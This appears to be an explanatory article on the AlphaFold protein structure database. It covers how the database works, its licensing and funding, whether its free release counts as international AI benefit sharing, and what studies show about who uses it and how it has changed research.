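# Free release of AI-generated science as international benefit sharing: the AlphaFold database

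## What the AlphaFold database is and what it gives away

The AlphaFold database is a free online collection of AI-predicted protein structures. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (Google DeepMind since 2023) and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), a public research institute near Cambridge in England, opened it in July 2021. By September 2026 the front page of EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* listed more than 260 million predictions. A private company computed most of them, and anyone in any country may download them for free, reuse them and build products on them. The database is therefore a good test case for the AI governance question of whether releasing what an AI system produces is a way of sharing AI's benefits internationally.

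### From sequence to structure

Proteins carry out most of the tasks in living cells. Each is a chain of smaller units called amino acids, folded into a three-dimensional shape. A protein's structure is that shape, recorded as the positions of its atoms. The shape largely determines what the protein can bind to, cut or carry, and so where a drug might block it. EMBL-EBI's *What are proteins?* gives the example of haemoglobin, the oxygen carrier in red blood cells, whose structure helped researchers understand how a single mutation causes sickle-cell anaemia.

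Reading the order of a protein's amino acids is cheap because it follows from the gene, but finding the protein's shape is expensive. A laboratory has to make the protein, purify it and, in the classic method, get it to form a crystal that can be studied with X-rays. Much of this is trial and error, and it can take years. When *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* (Varadi, Anyango and colleagues, 2021) introduced the new collection, UniProt, the standard public catalogue of protein sequences, held almost 220 million entries. After more than sixty years of work, the Protein Data Bank, the worldwide archive of experimental structures, covered some 55,000 distinct proteins, or about one in four thousand.

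AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2021 model, predicts a protein's structure from its amino-acid sequence, without laboratory experiments. It finds related sequences from other organisms and aligns them, because positions that change together across species are often neighbours in the folded chain. The model then computes atomic coordinates from this alignment. DeepMind trained it on structures that scientists had already deposited in public archives. In 2020 the organisers of CASP, a biennial contest that checks predictions against experimental results, recognised AlphaFold as a solution to the structure-prediction problem.

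The database provides two measures of confidence along with the coordinates, and users who ignore them can make serious errors. One of these, the pLDDT score, rates each amino acid from 0 to 100. Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues (2023) advise in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* that regions scoring above 90 are generally accurate enough for studying the sites where other molecules bind. Between 70 and 90, the backbone of the chain is reliable. Between 50 and 70, the prediction should be treated with caution, and a score below 50 often means that the stretch has no fixed shape.

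The other measure, the predicted aligned error, estimates how far one part of the protein may be out of place relative to another, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). The model can get two compact sections of a protein right individually while their predicted position relative to each other is unreliable, and only this second measure shows that. The files contain coordinates for every region, good or bad, so users have to judge which ones to rely on.

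### Five years of additions

At launch the database held over 360,000 structures, covering the proteomes (full sets of proteins) of humans and 20 other species, including the mouse, rice, the malaria parasite and the tuberculosis bacterium. In December 2021 the partners added structures for most of Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that curators check by hand, and in January 2022 they added structures for organisms on the World Health Organization's priority lists. In July 2022 they added most of the rest of UniProt, which took the total past 200 million. EMBL's *AlphaFold predicts structure of almost every catalogued protein known to science* announced this expansion.

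The quality of the predictions varied across the database. For Swiss-Prot and the selected species, DeepMind ran five models on each protein and kept the most confident result. It ran only one model on every other protein, and it left out very long proteins and all viral ones. In November 2022 the partners had to replace about 4% of the predictions because a numerical bug had degraded them.

The two organisations renewed their partnership in October 2025 and updated the collection, which had fallen behind UniProt. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* list the new total as 241,070,489 structures, up from 214,683,829. The update added some 65.7 million entries and removed 39.3 million, mostly because UniProt had retired the sequences. Another 175 million kept their existing coordinates.

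EMBL-EBI has since opened the database to predictions computed by outside groups, as its *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets* announced. EMBL-EBI's *Getting help and providing feedback* specifies that the predictions must come from AlphaFold 2 or its extension AlphaFold-Multimer, and that the dataset must have a coherent scientific theme. AlphaFold-Multimer predicts the structures of complexes, which are two or more protein chains bound together. Complexes matter because proteins rarely act alone.

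The March 2026 release added protein complexes. Han, Tsenkov and Venanzi, in *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*, started from about 31 million candidate pairs, and the partners added the 1.7 million predictions they trusted most. According to EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*, the chip-maker NVIDIA supplied the computing infrastructure. Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* reported that recreating the data would take about 17 million hours on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, which is nearly two thousand years on a single chip.

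Viruses were still the obvious gap in the database. Experiments on them are slow because some viruses do not grow in cell culture and others require high-security laboratories. According to Grove Lab's *Molecular Virology X Artificial Intelligence*, EMBL-EBI added the first large set of viral models in February 2026 with Viro3D, a collection of more than 85,000 models from 4,400 human and animal viruses. In September 2026 the partners opened a Pandemic Preparedness Portal, which gathers all the viral predictions and adds new ones.

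The new complexes come from Han, Narain and colleagues, in *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*. They took 2,812 viral proteomes from 23 families that infect humans and ran an accelerated version of AlphaFold-Multimer on every possible pair of proteins within each virus, about 1.7 million pairs. Roughly 8,000 predictions (5,279 pairs of different proteins and 2,749 pairs of identical ones) met their confidence threshold, less than half a percent of the total. The yield is low presumably because most proteins in a virus do not bind each other, though the researchers also suspect technical limits in the method. They grouped similar contact surfaces into 1,598 clusters, 471 of which had no detectable match among experimental structures. EMBL-EBI added another 4,681 viral complexes from the Atkinson Lab's Viral AlphaFold Database.

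The September partners were EMBL-EBI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Seoul National University, the University of Glasgow and the SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics. According to SIB's *Epidemic preparedness boost with new AI-generated knowledge on virus proteins*, the institute helped choose the viruses, supplied protein data for 699 of them and checked the predicted interactions for those proteins. It also reports that nearly 7,800 viral proteins have a predicted structure for the first time. The study's other authors include staff of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. Every institution on the author list is headquartered in a high-income country.

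The database's structures still come from AlphaFold 2 and its close relatives, not from AlphaFold 3, the 2024 model that also predicts how proteins bind other kinds of molecule. The database is also no longer the only one of its kind, or the most extensive. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an open atlas that researchers made with another tool, ESMFold2.

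### Who runs it, who pays and on what terms

EMBL-EBI hosts the database, organises the entries and links them to its other collections. Google DeepMind computed the original predictions, and the complete set is stored on Google's cloud service. NVIDIA and university groups provided some of the computing for the 2026 additions.

Only part of the database's funding is publicly known. Its host, EMBL-EBI, belongs to the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), an intergovernmental organisation. More than 20 member states fund EMBL, according to AI Singapore's *AlphaFold transforms biology for millions around the world* (2024), so taxpayers, mostly European ones, help pay for the host. Google DeepMind presumably paid for its own computing. The outside datasets have their own funders. For Viro3D, the University of Glasgow's *Scientists launch world’s most comprehensive human virus protein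 database* (2025) lists Wellcome, the Medical Research Council and the Medical Research Foundation. EMBL gave no budget or end date when it announced the renewed partnership in October 2025, so it is unclear how long the updates will continue and who will pay for them.

EMBL-EBI's *License and Disclaimer* places the AlphaFold database's data under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, adapt and sell the material as long as they credit the source. The grant is worldwide and irrevocable. A pharmaceutical company and a university laboratory get the same terms, and neither owes a fee or a share of later profits. DeepMind and outside groups each keep the copyright in their own predictions. EMBL-EBI's *Downloads* adds that the data have not been validated for clinical use and come without warranty, including any warranty that using them doesn't infringe someone else's rights.

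To find one structure, a user types the name of a protein, gene or organism into the website, or pastes in a sequence. The front page gives an example, a protein that may shield the malaria parasite from the immune system. Its predicted structure has an average pLDDT of 85.57, which is in the generally reliable band. The entry page shows the structure in a rotating viewer, coloured by confidence, and users can download the files there. Researchers can also download all the predictions for any of 48 organisms as a single archive, and programmers can query the database automatically.

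Downloading the full database is harder. In 2023 Varadi and colleagues reported that it was about 23 tebibytes and would take two and a half days to download on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. At 50 megabits per second, it would take about fifty days. Users also needed a Google account. Few people need the full set, but those who do, for instance to train their own model, need a fast connection and enough storage.

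### Outputs, models and public goods

The structures in the database are outputs of an AI model. The model itself is a trained system made up of code and weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Model access means being able to run the model on one's own inputs, either through a website that someone else operates or by downloading the code and weights.

The database contains only structures that have already been predicted. A biologist who alters a protein, designs a new one or sequences an unfamiliar organism will not find the structure there and has to compute it. They can do this with AlphaFold 2 because DeepMind has published its code and weights under open licences. Varadi and colleagues argue that the database is still useful because looking up a structure takes seconds, while computing one can take hours; many biologists are not used to scientific software; and it would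 be wasteful for thousands of laboratories to repeat the same calculations.

Economists describe what each kind of release creates using the concept of a public good. A public good is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can shut others out. A lighthouse beam is an example, whereas a sandwich has neither property. A global public good has both properties for people in all countries.

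The database does well on the first test. A million people can study the same malaria protein without degrading the file, though they might use up server capacity. The second test is harder to judge, because EMBL-EBI could in principle put up a paywall. But the licence lets people pass on the copies they already hold, so closing the site would cut users off from future updates while leaving the existing structures in circulation. The remaining barriers are mostly practical, such as a poor internet connection or a lack of training.

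A model on a rationed website, by contrast, is a private good in economic terms, even when it is free to use. It is rival because each prediction occupies a processor that nobody else can use at that moment, which is why an operator might set a daily quota. It is excludable because the operator decides who may log in and for what purpose, and can withdraw the service.

Downloadable weights are non-rival. Unity's *Parameters of AlphaFold* lists one copy, which a US university computing cluster downloaded in February 2023 and keeps for its own users, and this leaves no fewer weights for anyone else. Whether weights are also non-excludable depends on the terms. A developer cannot withdraw weights once it has published them under an open licence. If it sends them only to applicants it approves, it can exclude others, and economists would call the weights a club good. In both cases the user still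 needs a computer able to run the model, and computers are rival goods. Open weights can therefore meet the definition of a public good while remaining out of reach for a laboratory without the hardware, a problem that finished structures largely avoid.

International benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. These efforts don't always create a public good, a term that describes the thing released rather than the act of releasing it. For example, a government that gives computing time to one chosen country is sharing benefits without creating a public good.

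## The argument that free release counts as benefit sharing, and the objections

The literature on AI benefit sharing barely mentions the AlphaFold database. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, cite the AlphaFold 3 paper once, as evidence that AI can help produce scientific breakthroughs, and do not discuss the database. Anyone who wants to argue that the release was benefit sharing has to build the case from general principles. It would run roughly like this:

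1. Copying a finished structure costs almost nothing, so giving it to one more person takes nothing from anyone else.
2. Anyone, in any country, may use it for any purpose.
3. Structures help in areas where markets invest too little, such as the diseases of poor countries.
4. Publishing structures spreads less dangerous capability than publishing a general-purpose AI model.
5. A deliberate release of this kind therefore widens international access to AI's benefits at little risk, which is what benefit sharing means.

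### Testing the steps

Copying is nearly free, and once someone has paid for the computing, charging for downloads would only turn users away. Looking up a protein structure was free from the start, whereas running a model costs money every time. Dennis and colleagues calculated that in late 2024 moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, or around 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Those prices have been falling.

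The licence also excludes no country, whereas in January 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable in China, Iran and Russia. However, not everyone who is allowed to use the database is able to. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023. These figures matter less here than they would for a chatbot, because most of the database's direct users are biologists. But a biologist may lack a laboratory in which to test a prediction, or the training to know when to distrust one.

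The claim about markets is only partly right. Companies have little reason to study a parasite whose victims cannot afford the resulting drug. Free structures make such research cheaper, but someone still has to pay for the chemistry, the clinical trials and the factory, and the expected revenue is as low as before. Dennis and colleagues mention tools that could raise it, such as prizes and advance market commitments, in which funders promise to buy a product if someone develops it. The release also covered almost every catalogued protein, including those of most interest to profitable drug companies, rather than targeting neglected diseases.

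Dennis and colleagues argue that narrow AI applications raise fewer concerns about dual use (the use of a beneficial technology for harm) than general-purpose systems do. A file of atomic coordinates is narrower still, since it cannot write malicious code or answer follow-up questions. The risk is therefore lower, but it is not zero. The 2026 additions cover viruses that infect people, and nobody can withdraw a structure once others have copied it.

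Whether free release counts as benefit sharing depends on the definition. The database clearly meets the broad definition from Dennis and colleagues used so far. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, define benefit sharing more strictly, requiring that people get a fair share of what AI makes possible and that the sharing be safe. Their framework has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology while building the capacity to use it, and keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. The abstract names no particular AI system, but the framework can be applied to the database. The database does well on safety, but it redistributes no money and provides results rather than technology or skills. By this standard, free release is at most one part of benefit sharing.

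### Resources, access or proceeds

Dennis and colleagues sort benefit sharing into three types, according to what the giver provides. The database shares features with two of them but fits none exactly.

| Type of sharing | Examples | How the database compares |
|---|---|---|
| AI development resources | Computing power, data, technical talent, information about training | Developers can train new models on the structures, but most users treat them as findings about biology |
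| Access to AI systems | Applications, programming interfaces, open models | Users get what the model produced but cannot give it a protein of their own |
| Financial proceeds | Cash transfers, company shares, a global fund | No money changes hands, and whoever profits from a structure keeps the profit |

The nearest match in Dennis and colleagues' report is a box in the access section about AI for public goods and the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for 2030. In it, they call for steering AI towards the needs of low- and middle-income countries in areas such as health and agriculture. They note that some AI companies have shared technology with scientific institutions, citing DeepMind's partnership with the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical laboratory in London. They also suggest a global fund for such work, modelled on bodies like Gavi, which subsidises vaccines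 for poorer countries.

That passage is still about applications, which someone has to keep running. Finished results should have their own category, because a provider can cut off access to a system but cannot take back a downloaded structure. However, a protein structure is useful only to someone who works on that protein, while a recipient of money can spend it on whatever is most urgent.

### Five ways benefit sharing can fail

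Dennis and colleagues also warn that benefit sharing may be redundant, intractable, risky, constrained by geopolitics or coercive.

The most awkward of these objections for the database is probably redundancy, the worry that AI's benefits might spread through markets without any special effort. It is hard to imagine a market supplying 200 million structures at no charge. But AlphaFold 2's weights were open too, so groups with good hardware could have computed the structures they needed without the database. The time and computing it saves matter most to laboratories without that hardware, which are also the ones that benefit sharing is supposed to reach.

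The database looks strongest on tractability. Most schemes need many governments or companies to do something expensive, and their record on this is poor. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. The database needed only one company and one research institute, with no treaty. Maintaining it has been harder, as the lag before the 2025 update showed.

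Dennis and colleagues worry about competition as well as misuse. Sharing chips or training methods could bring more developers to the frontier of AI and tempt them to cut back on safety testing. But protein structures would do little to help anyone build a frontier general-purpose model.

Geopolitics has hardly affected the database. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips but not of published protein structures. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious for the capabilities that matter most strategically. If so, the release may have been easy partly because rival powers had little at stake, and it is weak evidence that developers or governments would be as generous with something of more strategic value.

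A country that builds its public services on a foreign AI system could be coerced through that dependence, for example by a threat to switch the system off unless the country changes some policy. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from the network of think tanks that advises the G7, warns that a small number of providers can restrict or withdraw access. The AlphaFold database gives its owners very little leverage of this kind, because the most they could threaten is to stop updating it.

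### Do developers owe the world their results?

A release can be beneficial even if the developer had no obligation to make it. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that there is an obligation. Their central claim is that everyone is morally entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies. Both work at Google DeepMind, so they are writing about the duties of companies like their employer. They state that the views are their own, and they never mention AlphaFold.

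Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments, and the one that bears most directly on AlphaFold starts from the shared stock of knowledge, which they call the "global tree of knowledge". Every invention draws on ideas, data and methods that people have built up over centuries and that no single company or country could have produced. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh derive two duties from this. The first is to add to the common pool after taking from it, which is a norm of science as a cooperative practice. The second is to give something back to the many people alive today whose work contributes to a breakthrough, including teachers, miners and taxpayers, because it is a joint effort.

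The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to arguments of this type because he thought people don't owe anyone payment just for passively enjoying a public good. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers aren't passive, because they use public knowledge on an industrial scale and earn money from it. Their reply seems right, and it applies to AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind trained on structures from public archives.

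They have more trouble showing that everyone is owed a share, because a child or a fisherman on a remote island may have contributed nothing to AI. They answer that nobody can trace contributions person by person, so the best practical policy is to spread the benefits to all. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't show that everyone contributed. They concede that a universal claim may need a further premise, such as common ownership of the earth's natural resources.

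Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that sharing research findings is enough, and suggest that reinvesting the material returns in people's education and health would be a richer contribution. They also count a good or service as a material benefit only if people are actually positioned to enjoy it, which rules out a theoretical opportunity that depends on other conditions being met. The benefit may be indirect, so a malaria patient could benefit from the database without ever using it. But until a drug reaches the patient, they have only an opportunity.

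One of their own examples shows how a free release can pass this test. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other carmakers use the patent without royalties. The belt spread quickly. Carmakers already had the factories and customers, so little work remained to get from the design to a belt in a car. Much more work remains between a predicted structure and a medicine, especially for diseases that few companies want to treat.

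The argument may also apply less strongly to AlphaFold. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh limit their claim to technologies that transform many aspects of life, with AI in general as the main candidate, whereas AlphaFold 2 performs the single task of predicting protein structures.

### Objections of principle

The most basic complaint is that the giver alone decides what to give. DeepMind and EMBL-EBI chose the proteins, the model and the timing, and did not include viruses until 2026. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, raise this problem for AI as a whole, without mentioning AlphaFold. They warn that "sharing" may mirror dependency, and that countries outside the rich world want control over AI as well as a share of what it produces. The database's breadth partly answers the complaint about who chooses. Because it includes nearly every catalogued protein, nobody had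 to prioritise cancer over malaria. Outside groups can now contribute predictions too, but the partners still set the conditions and do not accept results from AlphaFold 3.

A related objection is that a gift creates no entitlement. The licence is irrevocable, so users may keep the structures they have, which is worth more than most promises of aid. But they can't demand corrections, updates or the results of the next model. This matters for planning because, as Dennis and colleagues point out, a country that comes to rely on promised benefits can end up more vulnerable than before if the giver withdraws them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would say that "gift" is the wrong word, since the developer is meeting part of an obligation. That matters morally, but no court could make Google DeepMind meet the rest.

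Critics might also worry that free data will replace money or a say in decisions. Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024) distinguishes sharing the benefits of AI from sharing power over it, and the database shares only the benefits. Dennis and colleagues note that recipients may prefer cash to goods of the same value because they can spend it on anything. A health ministry with empty clinics might well prefer the cash. A company could also point to its free release when asked for payment or a say in its decisions. The objection would be serious if the database had displaced something that poorer countries would otherwise have received, but nobody has shown that it did. Governments can still tax the profits that companies make using the free structures.

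The strongest objection is that those best equipped to use free data gain most from it. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) observe in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that many of the societies that could benefit most from advanced AI lack the resources, infrastructure or training to use it. If a well-funded laboratory can act on a thousand structures and a poor one on ten, the release helps both but widens the gap between them. How unequal the use has been is an empirical question. Defenders can reply that ten useful structures are better than none, and that benefit sharing requires access rather than equal results. This reply works for the definition Dennis and colleagues use, but not for the one Adan and colleagues use, which requires the distribution to be fair.

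### What the suppliers of the inputs can claim

The people who filled the public archives of protein structures and sequences have a more specific claim to AlphaFold's benefits than humanity at large, because the model could not exist without their data. Public funders paid for much of this work over several decades. *Democratising AI* (2023) gives compensation for the labour and creativity behind training data as one reason to share AI profits. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) adds that the country where an AI company is headquartered may not have the only legitimate claim on its profits, because data contributors and public research in many other countries may have helped create them.

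Free release is a fairly good return for structural biologists. They put their structures into an open archive and got back a much larger open collection that they have the skills to use. It is a less good return for the countries whose plants, animals and microbes supplied the sequences.

The rules for those countries come from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty in force since 1993, and its Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014. Under this system of access and benefit sharing, a company that wants a plant sample from another country may need that country's permission and an agreement on what it will give in return. The system was designed for users who needed the physical sample, but once a laboratory publishes a gene sequence online, anyone can work from the sequence alone.

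Poisot's *Predictive models and the changing value of data* argues that AlphaFold makes this gap more important. When governments drew up the rules, a sequence was worth only what people could then do with it. Now a model can turn that sequence into a structure that helps in designing a drug, so publishing it gives away more value than before. Poisot, who likes AlphaFold and considers open science compatible with benefit sharing, concludes that data from poorer countries are at greater risk of being "pillaged for profits". He overstates a little when he describes the predictions as lab-quality, since their reliability varies a lot, but his point about value doesn't depend on every prediction being good.

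Past experience supports the concern. Wiaterek and Snoeij write that countries supplying genetic resources have usually not received the benefits of the resulting research, such as pandemic-related products, despite several international agreements. The AlphaFold database does not change this, because it gives every country the same files whether or not that country supplied any sequences, and a company that develops a drug from one of these files only has to credit the source.

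Charging for the structures would hurt the laboratories with the least money. A better approach is to keep the data free and collect payment later from companies that profit. The biodiversity convention's members adopted a version of this in November 2024 and launched it in February 2025 as the Cali Fund. Large companies in industries that rely on sequence data should contribute, with 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue as a guide. They don't have to trace which sequences they used. The listed industries include AI services related to sequence data, while universities and public databases are not expected to pay. At least half the money should support Indigenous peoples and local communities. The weakness is that contributions are voluntary unless a country makes them compulsory in its own law.

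The World Health Organization's (WHO) talks concern pathogens. Its member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left out the most disputed part, an annex on how countries would share pathogen samples and sequences and what they would get in return. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. Member states aimed to settle the annex at their May 2026 assembly, and no country can sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex.

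Suppose a country publishes the sequence of a new virus, and the partners add predicted structures of the virus's proteins to the database. The country can download the structures for free, and so can every vaccine manufacturer in the world. Only an arrangement like the annex would entitle the country to any of the vaccine those manufacturers make.

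## Who uses the database and what it has changed

Critics of free release expect the best-equipped laboratories to gain most from it, and part of that prediction can now be tested. Visitor counts show how widely the database is used, and publication records show which countries produce research with its structures. Researchers have studied what AlphaFold changed by comparing proteins, laboratories or universities before and after its release. None of these comparisons can separate the effect of the database from that of AlphaFold 2's code, which DeepMind published in the same month.

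### Counting users

*AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,501,953 users of the website and more than 18,000 downloads of proteome archives. *AI is transforming science* (Manyika and Hassabis, 2026) gives a lower total of more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries, with more than a third of the researchers in low- and middle-income countries. James Manyika is a senior executive at Google and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, so these last figures are the developer's own.

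Growth over time cannot explain the gap, since Google DeepMind (2025) was already using the 3 million figure within days of the larger count. Neither source defines a user. Web statistics often count browsers, so a biologist with a laptop and an office computer may be counted twice, and perhaps only one of the totals corrects for this. The term "researcher" is also loose, since Google DeepMind elsewhere calls the 3 million "users" and website visits don't show whether a visitor is a professor or a teenager. Both totals also miss people who find the structures through the other databases and viewing programs that now include them.

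Google DeepMind earlier reported 2 million researchers, including 600,000 users in low- and middle-income countries. It later reported 3 million, including 1 million in those countries. If these figures were exact, those countries would account for 30% of the first 2 million users and about 40% of the next million. But all four figures are rounded minimums, so they only suggest that the share is rising.

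The company's estimate that the database has saved up to a billion years of research deserves less weight. Five years of work on each of 200 million structures would add up to a billion years, but nobody would have tried to determine most of those structures.

Low- and middle-income countries have about a third of the database's users but about 84% of the world's population. Dividing each group's share of users by its share of people gives 0.4 for these countries and 4.2 for rich ones, so use per head is roughly a tenth as high in the poorer countries.

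That measure is harsh because most people in any country have no reason to look up a protein. A fairer one would compare a country's use of the database with how much life-science research it already does.

### Who publishes with AlphaFold

A 2026 preprint on AlphaFold's spread makes that comparison possible. It searched an open index of scholarly works for life-science papers from 2019 to 2025 that mention AlphaFold or cite one of four landmark papers on the 2018 model, AlphaFold 2, the database and AlphaFold 3. The search found about 29,000 papers from 152 countries and regions. When several countries shared a paper, each was credited with a fraction of it. The count can include papers that mention or cite AlphaFold but did not use the database.

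In the preprint's country totals, grouped by World Bank income level, low- and middle-income countries account for only 24% of AlphaFold-related papers but about 40% of other life-science papers. They make up just over a third of the database's users, which is close to their share of life-science research, but they fall behind in turning structures into publications.

Researchers in China and India wrote nearly four-fifths of the AlphaFold-related papers from low- and middle-income countries. The other countries in this group together produced about 13% of other life-science papers but 5% of AlphaFold-related ones.

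| Country | AlphaFold-related papers | Other life-science papers | AlphaFold papers per 1,000 others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United Kingdom | 1,832 | 109,591 | 16.7 |
| United States | 7,929 | 586,756 | 13.5 |
| China | 4,430 | 594,931 | 7.4 |
| India | 854 | 142,387 | 6.0 |
| Brazil | 221 | 54,193 | 4.1 |
| Nigeria | 14 | 11,702 | 1.2 |

Some of this gap may reflect specialisation. About seven in ten AlphaFold papers are in molecular biology, so a country whose scientists mostly work in other fields would rank low even with perfect access. The smallest totals are also unreliable. North Korea has 8.5 AlphaFold papers against 87 other papers, a rate that probably comes from mislabelled South Korean addresses.

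The preprint's main analysis groups countries by their research strength before AlphaFold, measured by a combination of research spending as a share of GDP and earlier life-science output. The strongest 30% include India, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, so the grouping does not separate rich countries from poor ones. Strong countries are at the centre of the co-authorship network, and weaker ones mostly collaborate with them.

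In a separate check by income group, high-income countries took up AlphaFold first and low-income countries last, with some catching up by upper-middle-income countries after 2021. The size of the delay is less clear than the order, because the preprint's supplement gives 21 months as the extra wait in low-income countries in one place and as the median lag itself in another. The lag is also measured from December 2018, well before the database existed.

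### What changed in the laboratory

The rate at which scientists deposited experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank hardly changed after the July 2021 release, which suggests that predictions have not replaced experiments. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024. They removed near-duplicates and coronavirus proteins, which would have distorted the count. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so scientists were not just finishing old projects.

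AlphaFold changed how researchers determine protein structures by X-ray crystallography. The experiment yields a pattern of scattered X-rays, and researchers have to work backwards from it to the protein's shape. The usual shortcut, molecular replacement, starts from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, researchers used it for just under half of the proteins that had no close relative among experimentally determined structures. Afterwards that share rose by 21 percentage points, because a prediction could serve as the starting point. By the end of the period, among the molecular-replacement structures of such proteins that had a named starting model, more than half started from an AlphaFold prediction.

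There are good reasons to keep doing experiments. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. A prediction also usually gives a protein's default shape, while a biologist may need its shape with a drug attached. Structural biologists may also keep doing experiments simply because that is what they are trained to do.

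The two economists tested whether free structures affected other biologists by comparing proteins that already had an experimental structure with those that did not. About 7% of the roughly 570,000 proteins in Swiss-Prot already had one, so AlphaFold gave the researchers studying them little new information. The rest gained a predicted structure almost at once. If the lack of a structure had been holding back research, work on these proteins should have grown faster than work on the first group.

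Hill and Stein estimate that after the database's release, basic research on previously unsolved proteins rose by about 23% relative to research on solved ones, excluding papers that only reported structures. The abstract of the working-paper version gives a range of 15 to 40%. Interest in unsolved proteins was already rising gradually before 2021, which weakens the comparison, but the increase after the release exceeded that trend. The estimate is relative, so scientists may have moved from one set of proteins to another without doing more research overall.

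Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They sorted the Protein Data Bank's entries into families of similar proteins and measured how often scientists chose a family that nobody had studied before. That share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After AlphaFold 2 the decline stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The change appeared mainly among proteins with confident predictions and in papers that cited AlphaFold. Papers that did not cite it showed no clear change in trend, which makes a general shift in what scientists chose to study a less likely explanation.

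### Do AlphaFold's users produce more?

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found a much larger difference in experimental work. They followed researchers and laboratories from 2018 to early 2025 and matched those who built on AlphaFold 2 with similar ones who did not, accounting for publication history, discipline, location and work on COVID-19. The AlphaFold group deposited 45% to 49% more protein structures than the baseline. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab carried it out and kept control of the methods and conclusions.

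This finding and the flat total in Hill and Stein could both be right, though they seem to conflict. According to Sun and colleagues, papers citing AlphaFold 2 accounted for 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024. If their authors produced 45% more than they otherwise would have, the worldwide total would be only about 7% higher, which is easy to miss. The other explanation is selection, since ambitious, well-funded laboratories may have been quicker to try AlphaFold and would have deposited more structures anyway. Matching on past publications can't remove differences in ambition or new funding, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson do not claim to have shown causation. They also treat anyone who has cited AlphaFold once as exposed to it from then on.

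The gains in ordinary publications were small, at 2.5% for individual researchers and 5.1% for laboratories. Laboratories that used AlphaFold in their methods, rather than citing it in passing, published 11.5% more. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson suggest that larger teams can fit a new tool into their work more easily. That would support the critics' worry about who gains most.

However, universities that publish less in leading journals have increased their share of structural biology papers. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) divides the world's top 500 universities into four groups that each produced a quarter of the papers in 17 leading journals. The top group has 12 universities and the bottom group has 364. The bottom group's share of structural biology papers in those journals rose from just above 24% to nearly 29% within two years of the first AlphaFold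 model, and reached 30% in 2023.

The timing weakens the claim that AlphaFold caused this. Most of the rise came before AlphaFold 2 and the database were available, and the statistical model counts every year from 2019 as "after AlphaFold". The 2018 version of AlphaFold beat its competitors but was not accurate enough to replace experiments, so it seems unlikely to have opened up the leading journals so quickly.

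The figures for protein research outside structural biology are more convincing. There the bottom group's share stayed flat until AlphaFold 2, then rose from 26% to 30% in two years. Divakaruni and colleagues found no similar shift in non-protein papers or in less prestigious journals. But the pandemic also led to much more research on coronavirus proteins in the same years, and comparing with non-protein papers would not remove the effect of that increase.

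A later abstract of *AI-qualizing Science* adds that lower-ranked universities came to depend less on collaborators at top-ranked ones. Poorer countries could still be at the edge of the research network, because even a university ranked 400th in the world is well equipped by global standards. The study does not cover the thousands of institutions outside the top 500.

### From a structure to a treatment

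Basic researchers have responded to the new structures, but there is little sign yet that drug developers have. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether candidate drug molecules bind to particular proteins, an early step in finding a medicine. They found no significant shift through 2024 towards proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly solved. The estimate is imprecise, and much of this work is done by companies and never published, so they could have missed a modest effect.

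Citations suggest a similar delay. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely as baseline structural biology papers to be cited in a clinical article, but found no such advantage for researchers or laboratories. By June 2025, only four clinical articles had directly cited any of the three core AlphaFold 2 papers.

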